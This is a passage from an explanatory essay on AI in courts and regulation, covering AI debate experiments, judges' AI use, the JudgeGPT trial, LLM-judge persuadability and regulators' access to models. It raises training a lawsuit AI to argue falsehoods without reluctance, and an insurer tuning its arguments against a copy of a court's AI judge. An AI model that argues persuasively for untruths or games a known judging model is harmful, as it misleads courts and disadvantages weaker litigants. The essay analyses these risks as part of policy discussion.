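In Carro and colleagues' experiment, as in court, each AI defended an assigned side regardless of what it would have said if asked neutrally. But developers train models such as Claude to be truthful, and the researchers had to instruct the debaters to keep to their positions because they might otherwise have drifted toward agreement. Earlier work by several of the same researchers found that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe. Some of the small advantage of arguing for the truth may therefore come from models being reluctant or clumsy when they argue for a falsehood, and a company could train that out of a system built to win lawsuits.

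The two sides also had at most 600 words between them, which left little room for an obfuscated argument with 200 steps. The experiment therefore did not test the failure that worries debate theorists most. In a real case over the fracture, the insurer could submit a long technical report and hundreds of pages of supporting studies.

Researchers can measure accuracy only on questions with known answers. One statement in each pair was true, and the researchers could look up which. A court, however, may have to decide what a reasonable driver would have done, or how much compensation to award for a painful arm, and nobody can check those decisions against a known answer. Both statements in a legal dispute can also be partly wrong.

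Neither copy of Claude had private facts, such as an insurer's records of past settlements. The debaters also had nothing to gain from winning, while an insurer with 1,000 similar claims could test arguments on thousands of mock judges and keep those that worked.

Other differences favour the court. Judges are trained to weigh evidence, can spend weeks on a case, and can demand the source document for a disputed sentence. Carro and colleagues' participants read one debate and could not question the debaters or look anything up. It is unclear how much questions would have helped, since Elasky and colleagues found no significant benefit from letting an AI judge ask them. Checking quotations against the documents probably matters more.

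Carro and colleagues also did not have human experts argue the same questions before the same kind of judges. The judges' 58 percent accuracy with AI on both sides would be slightly better than with human experts if people choosing between two human experts are right 55 percent of the time, but much worse if they are right 70 percent of the time.

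## Giving judges and regulators their own AI

The people who judged Claude against Claude had no AI of their own, but under the parity argument the court would have one too. The judge in the injury case could ask it to check the insurer's report on the fracture against the hospital records. It might also help her keep up with the extra filings, as she must for the argument's fifth premise to hold.

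### How judges use AI now

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025, of whom 112 replied. About 62 percent of those who replied had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22 percent did so daily or weekly. The most common use was legal research, followed by reviewing documents. Judges preferred tools built for legal work to general chatbots. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, so the true figures could be quite different. If none of the 390 who did not reply used AI, 14 percent of the sample would be users.

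Some judges use AI for much more than research. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that federal judges are trying AI for drafting jury instructions and questions to ask at hearings, and that one used it during a hearing to research a point that had just come up. In Minnesota Lawyer (2026), a judge says that if he were asked to decide an age discrimination case without a trial, he would upload all the evidence and ask the AI to identify statements that appear discriminatory. He and two colleagues also use AI to help draft orders, though all three say they do not rely on it to decide how to rule.

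Rules on AI use vary from one judge's office to the next. In the survey by Jaitley and colleagues, a third of judges allowed their staff to use AI, 20 percent prohibited it, 18 percent discouraged it without a formal ban, and 24 percent had no official policy. The federal courts' interim guidance of July 2025 permits AI but cautions judges against delegating core functions such as deciding cases. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated the same year, advises against using AI for legal research, which was the most common use among the American judges surveyed.

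In a Texas election case, a federal appeals court commented on an interview in which the trial judge had described using AI in his work. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), the court quoted a senator's view that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment" and added that the public must not get the impression that judges outsource their judgment.

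*The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) describes a language model used in the courts of Shenzhen, China. The model covers 85 steps of the judicial process and almost all civil and commercial cases. The paper lists over-reliance and unclear responsibility among the concerns.

Many American judges would have to teach themselves to use AI, since 45 percent of those surveyed said that court administrators had not offered them any training in it. Artigliere and colleagues write that when digital evidence became common, the magistrate judges who handled most disputes about it became knowledgeable, while many other judges learned more slowly. If AI follows the same pattern, judges' skill with it will vary, and the claimant may get a judge who can't use it well.

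### Advocates who study the justices

The US Supreme Court is an example of a court that has fallen behind the lawyers who appear before it in using AI. TaxProf Blog's *The AI Arms Race in Supreme Court Litigation May Be Asymmetric* identifies three imbalances. First, private lawyers are freer to experiment, while courts have to worry about security and legitimacy. Justice Amy Coney Barrett said that the Court did not use generative AI because it would be insecure, and Justice Clarence Thomas said of AI, "I don't even know what that is." Second, large law firms have far more money to spend on AI. Third, much more public information is available about the justices than about the advocates. A justice who hears 70 cases a year for 20 years leaves a record of questions in 1,400 cases, while Paul Clement, the advocate with the most appearances, has argued 124.

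Neal Katyal, who argued against President Trump's tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, said in a TED talk that he prepared with an AI built on Harvey, a commercial legal product, and trained on every question the justices had asked in 25 years of oral argument. He says it predicted several of their questions and found an argument that could win over Chief Justice John Roberts, who then accepted it. Katyal's side won, but one case can't show whether the AI made a difference. No judge in the survey of federal judges reported using Harvey, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* (2026).

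Independent tests suggest such tools are useful but limited. Princeton CITP's *Facts & Fictions* (2026) found that AI simulations of the justices covered the main legal issues well, but even the best model raised at most 41 percent of the detailed issues the real justices raised. The simulations also almost never asked hypothetical questions, which justices often use to test an argument.

An advocate who anticipates questions may give better answers, which helps the court. The danger is greater if the AI learns which weak arguments a particular judge tends to accept. Both sides can study the same public transcripts at the Supreme Court, but in a local court with few published decisions, only a party that litigates there often, such as the insurer, can build a similar record.

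The Court could narrow some of these gaps, for example by buying a secure AI system. Even a modest one would help the justices check what the parties tell them. However, the Court could not make its past questions private again.

### The limit of human time

A judge who reads everything herself can get through only a limited amount of material. Judicature, a journal for judges, cites a common estimate that an experienced lawyer or paralegal needs an hour to summarise 25 pages of testimony. At that rate, summarising the 40,000 pages in the McDonald's case would take one person 1,600 hours, or 40 working weeks.

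Curl and colleagues expect judges to respond to a flood of AI-generated work either by taking longer to decide cases or by delegating more of them. Delay pushes claimants who need money towards worse settlements, and delegation can lower the quality of decisions. Some state courts overwhelmed by debt-collection suits have already handed cases to court assistants or run "judgeless courtrooms" with lax rules of evidence.

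Arbel roughly estimates that AI will increase the volume of litigation between twofold and fivefold. Even if AI could do its share of a judge's work instantly, she would have to hand over half of the work she now does on each case to keep up with twice as many. With five times as many, she would have to hand over four-fifths, so a case that takes her ten hours today would get two hours. Longer filings would leave her even less time for each page.

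Hiring more judges would avoid this, but it would cost a lot. Arbel calculated that moving all American spending on civil legal aid, about $2.7 billion, to the federal courts would increase their capacity by at most 30 percent, though they would probably need to double it. Moving the money would also take help away from the people the parity argument is meant to serve. Curl and colleagues are more hopeful, because governments could raise the money in other ways, such as by taxing companies that finance lawsuits in return for a share of the winnings.

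#### An experiment with 1,559 judges

The best evidence on whether AI can help judges keep up comes from Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. One group received an assistant called JudgeGPT and six lectures on using it. Another received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the control group took only that course. JudgeGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. For each question, it searched about 129,000 judicial opinions and statutes, gave the model the ten most relevant passages, and cited them in footnotes so judges could check them.

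Courts with more judges in the group that received both JudgeGPT and the targeted lectures resolved more cases. In a district with the median share of such judges, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 percent. Appeals fell slightly, and the judges did not report working longer hours. Judges who had the targeted lectures used the tool about four times as much as those who had only the general course. Giving a court comparable AI may therefore achieve little without teaching its judges to use it.

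The gain is small compared with a doubling of cases. If a court that resolves 1,000 cases a year gets 6.3 percent faster while filings rise to 2,000, its backlog still grows by 937 cases a year. A full rollout might do better, since many judges in these districts did not have the tool and current models are much stronger than GPT-4. But the judges used it mainly to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting, and the targeted lectures steered them towards tasks such as summarising and improving text. These tasks leave most of the judging to the judge, which is reassuring but limits how much time AI can save.

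The experiment also provides little evidence of whether the decisions were right. A litigant who cannot afford to appeal will not appeal a bad ruling. Mehmood and colleagues did measure the quality of the judges' opinions, though a well-written opinion can still get the facts wrong. They had a GPT model compare opinions that the same judge had written before and after the experiment. Its choices matched those of experienced lawyers 71 percent of the time, close to the 73 percent agreement between the lawyers.

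A British research team that interviewed senior judges proposed a randomised trial that would also measure litigants' satisfaction and whether they thought the process was fair, according to the Law Gazette. Those outcomes matter if people accept a loss partly because a human heard them. One judge told the team that people "take comfort from having a human face".

### Keeping up or deciding

A judge who relies on an AI's summary or recommendation can get through more cases, but she may no longer be the one deciding them. In the age discrimination example, the AI's summary determines which statements the judge sees. If it leaves out the most damaging remark, she may never read that remark, even though she writes the ruling herself. The plaintiff's lawyer would probably point it out, so opposing parties can help correct the court's AI as well as each other's. They could do this better if they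 saw the AI's summary before the judge ruled, much as some American judges show the parties tentative rulings before a hearing.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, a human and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. Combinations also did better when the human alone was more accurate than the AI. A judge who receives an AI's recommendation may therefore do worse than the better of the two would alone, although the experiments are now old and few of them involved judges.

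Suppose an AI recommends the right outcome in 90 percent of cases. A judge who rejects half of its wrong recommendations and a tenth of its right ones will be correct only 86 percent of the time. To improve on the AI, she has to be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. If the AI were right only 75 percent of the time, the same judge would raise accuracy to 80 percent. So the better the AI becomes, the harder it is for a human to improve accuracy by overruling it.

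Judges still have reasons not to simply follow a good AI. Nobody can measure its accuracy on many legal questions, and a judge might catch rare but very serious errors that barely affect its average accuracy. In these calculations, nobody is also trying to influence the AI's advice, whereas a court's AI would read documents written by parties who want to win.

#### Whether advocates can sway an AI judge

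*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this last problem by having AI models argue real appeal cases before other models acting as judges. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate typically won 58 to 71 percent of the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63 percent and more than 90 percent of the time, according to beSpacific's *Persuadability and LLMs as Legal Decision Tools*. The Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* reports that the effect was statistically significant for all 20 models and set-ups tested as judges.

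If two advocates argued every case twice, swapping sides in between, one who won 71 percent of the time would have to win at least 42 percent of the cases from both sides. The outcome of those cases would depend on who was arguing rather than on the facts or the law. For an advocate who won 58 percent of the time, the share won from both sides would be at least 16 percent.

If the claimant and the insurer had equally good models, neither would have this advantage on average. The result supports giving both sides comparable AI, and it also means that inequality between the sides is a greater risk when a court relies on an AI recommendation. Human judges can also be persuaded, and the experiment did not compare them with the models. But an insurer that knows which model the court uses can test its arguments on a copy thousands of times, which it cannot do with a human judge.

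#### How models decide cases

Models also respond to different features of a case than judges do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an appeal in a fictional war-crimes case that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The researchers had varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Like the law students who had taken the same test, GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent but not to sympathy, while the judges did the opposite. Norton and Rapoport (2025), in *I'll Be the Judge of That!*, quote Posner and Saran's view that a judge's willingness to depart from the rules can be a strength.

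Whether that is true depends on the case. A claimant who missed a deadline because she was in hospital may want a judge who bends the rules, while the insurer wants one who applies them. Posner's later work was less flattering to humans. In a lecture in April 2026, he discussed a test about which state's law should apply to a dispute, in which human judges were inconsistent and sometimes wrong, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

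Results in other tests varied with the task. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, gave several models the exam for members of the Polish body that decides disputes over public contracts. The models did well enough on the knowledge test, but none passed the written part. When models graded the written answers, their marks often differed from the official examiners'. Current models might well pass. Johnson, Bilgin and Licato (2026), in *The Judge Effect in Two-Round Legal Debate on LegalBench*, found that adding an AI judge to a debate between two AI advocates made answers to contract questions more accurate, even when all three ran on the same model. Those questions had known answers, and neither advocate represented a client.

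Curl and colleagues object to replacing judges with AI even if the technical problems are solved. They think the US Constitution probably requires human judges in federal courts, and worry that private companies would gain influence over decisions. They are more open to AI arbitration when both sides freely choose it. Someone facing a debt-collection suit, for example, might prefer a quick answer from an AI to waiting years for a judge.

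### When the regulator's opponent built the model

A regulator that reviews an electricity company's request for a price increase can buy the same AI as the company. A regulator that oversees AI developers has a harder problem, because the company under investigation may have built the best model and may not have released it. Regulators need access to such a model both to test its safety and to use it in their own work, but permission to test it does not necessarily let them use it to analyse the company's documents.

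In the European Union, the law governs the regulator's access to AI models. Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model through a software interface or to its source code. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the access is for checking compliance and investigating serious risks, and the Commission does not get a copy of the model to keep.

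The UK AI Security Institute depends more on developers' cooperation than the Commission does. It tests leading models before release under voluntary agreements and cannot legally require access, so a developer can decide which version the institute sees and for how long. In return, the institute may see a model before the public does. The Commission has the power to evaluate models, but developers do not need its approval to release them.

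Both bodies also need people who know what to test. The Commission's AI Office reported in 2025 that it had more than 125 staff, but these included lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists. The UK institute hired Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, to lead research. A developer's staff will still know far more about how it trained a particular model, and they can run tests for months before an outside team starts.

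A regulator could use the developer's public model to make up for a small staff, but that would create two problems. If the company had used the same model to write its safety report, the regulator's copy might miss the report's mistakes. The company might also be able to see the regulator's questions, unless the contract and the technical set-up prevented it. An open-weight model on the regulator's own computers would avoid both problems, but such models are usually several months behind. The Law Society of Ireland similarly says that courts may need to run models on their own hardware to protect privacy.

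Unlike a judge in a civil trial, a regulator can withhold a decision until it understands the evidence if the law requires a company to prove that a product is safe before selling it. The regulator then doesn't need to win an argument against a stronger AI. However, the AI Act does not require such approval for general-purpose models. Once a model is on the market, officials have to find the problem and justify acting on it, and weaker tools put them at the greatest disadvantage at this stage.

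### Remedies that do not need equal AI

Some changes to procedure could help a judge or regulator whose AI is weaker than the parties'. The simplest is a limit on length. In the original contest over $100,000, the insurer did 16,000 units of work and the claimant 4,000, and she won 20 percent of the time. If the court could limit each side to 4,000 units, she would win half the time and total work would fall by 60 percent.

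Courts can limit what the parties file, but not the work behind it. An insurer could have its AI write 500 versions of a 20-page brief and submit the best one. A page limit would still protect the judge's time, but it would help the claimant less. It could also hurt a party whose case is sound but takes many pages to prove.

Courts can also decide issues in stages. If the fracture is older than the accident, the judge does not need to hear about lost wages. Suppose a case has five issues that each take 20 hours, and the first one ends the case 40 percent of the time. Deciding it first reduces the average work from 100 hours to 68. But wrongly finding that the fracture was older would end the claim before the judge heard anything else. Engstrom also notes hints that time limits and splitting trials into stages tend to favour defendants.

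#### Neutral experts and checkable claims

A federal judge who cannot choose between two reports on the fracture can appoint an independent expert and have the parties share the cost. Curl and colleagues report one state judge's view that this could end the "battle of experts", in which specialists become advocates for whoever hired them. Federal judges can also appoint a special master, a neutral person who manages a complicated part of the case, such as a dispute about how one side's AI searched its documents.

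A neutral expert has no reason to mislead the judge, but the judge still has no way to tell whether the expert is right, so in practice the expert may decide the issue. The appointment also adds little independence if the expert relies on the same AI model as the parties. A court could reduce that risk by requiring the expert to examine the scan before reading any AI analysis of it.

A duty to present claims in checkable form would help the judge directly. Each factual statement in a report would have to cite the exact page, image or calculation that supports it, much as JudgeGPT's footnotes do. The judge's staff could then check a random sample. If a report makes 100 claims and they check ten, any one false claim has a 10 percent chance of being caught. When a false claim is worth $1,000 to the insurer, a penalty of more than $10,000 would make it unprofitable on average. If cheap AI could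 check all 100 reliably, a penalty of just over $1,000 would be enough.

The court's AI could be weaker than the insurer's and still do this job, because comparing a quotation with a document is much easier than writing the report. But the duty, like the judge's own checks, does little to help with disputes that no document can settle. Self-represented litigants would need help complying with it, and judges would have to avoid punishing honest mistakes as if they were lies.

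#### Publicly funded tools

Governments could also pay for legal technology and offer it to everyone. Engstrom doubts this will happen soon, but he finds some versions easier to imagine, such as courts employing technologists who work with magistrate judges to search the parties' documents. The insurer would then no longer control the software that selects which of its files the claimant sees.

A public tool for predicting outcomes would be harder to build. Judges would be reluctant to offer one, because a prediction from the court might make it look as though the court had already decided the case. The larger obstacle is that courts, like claimants, lack the insurers' private settlement records.
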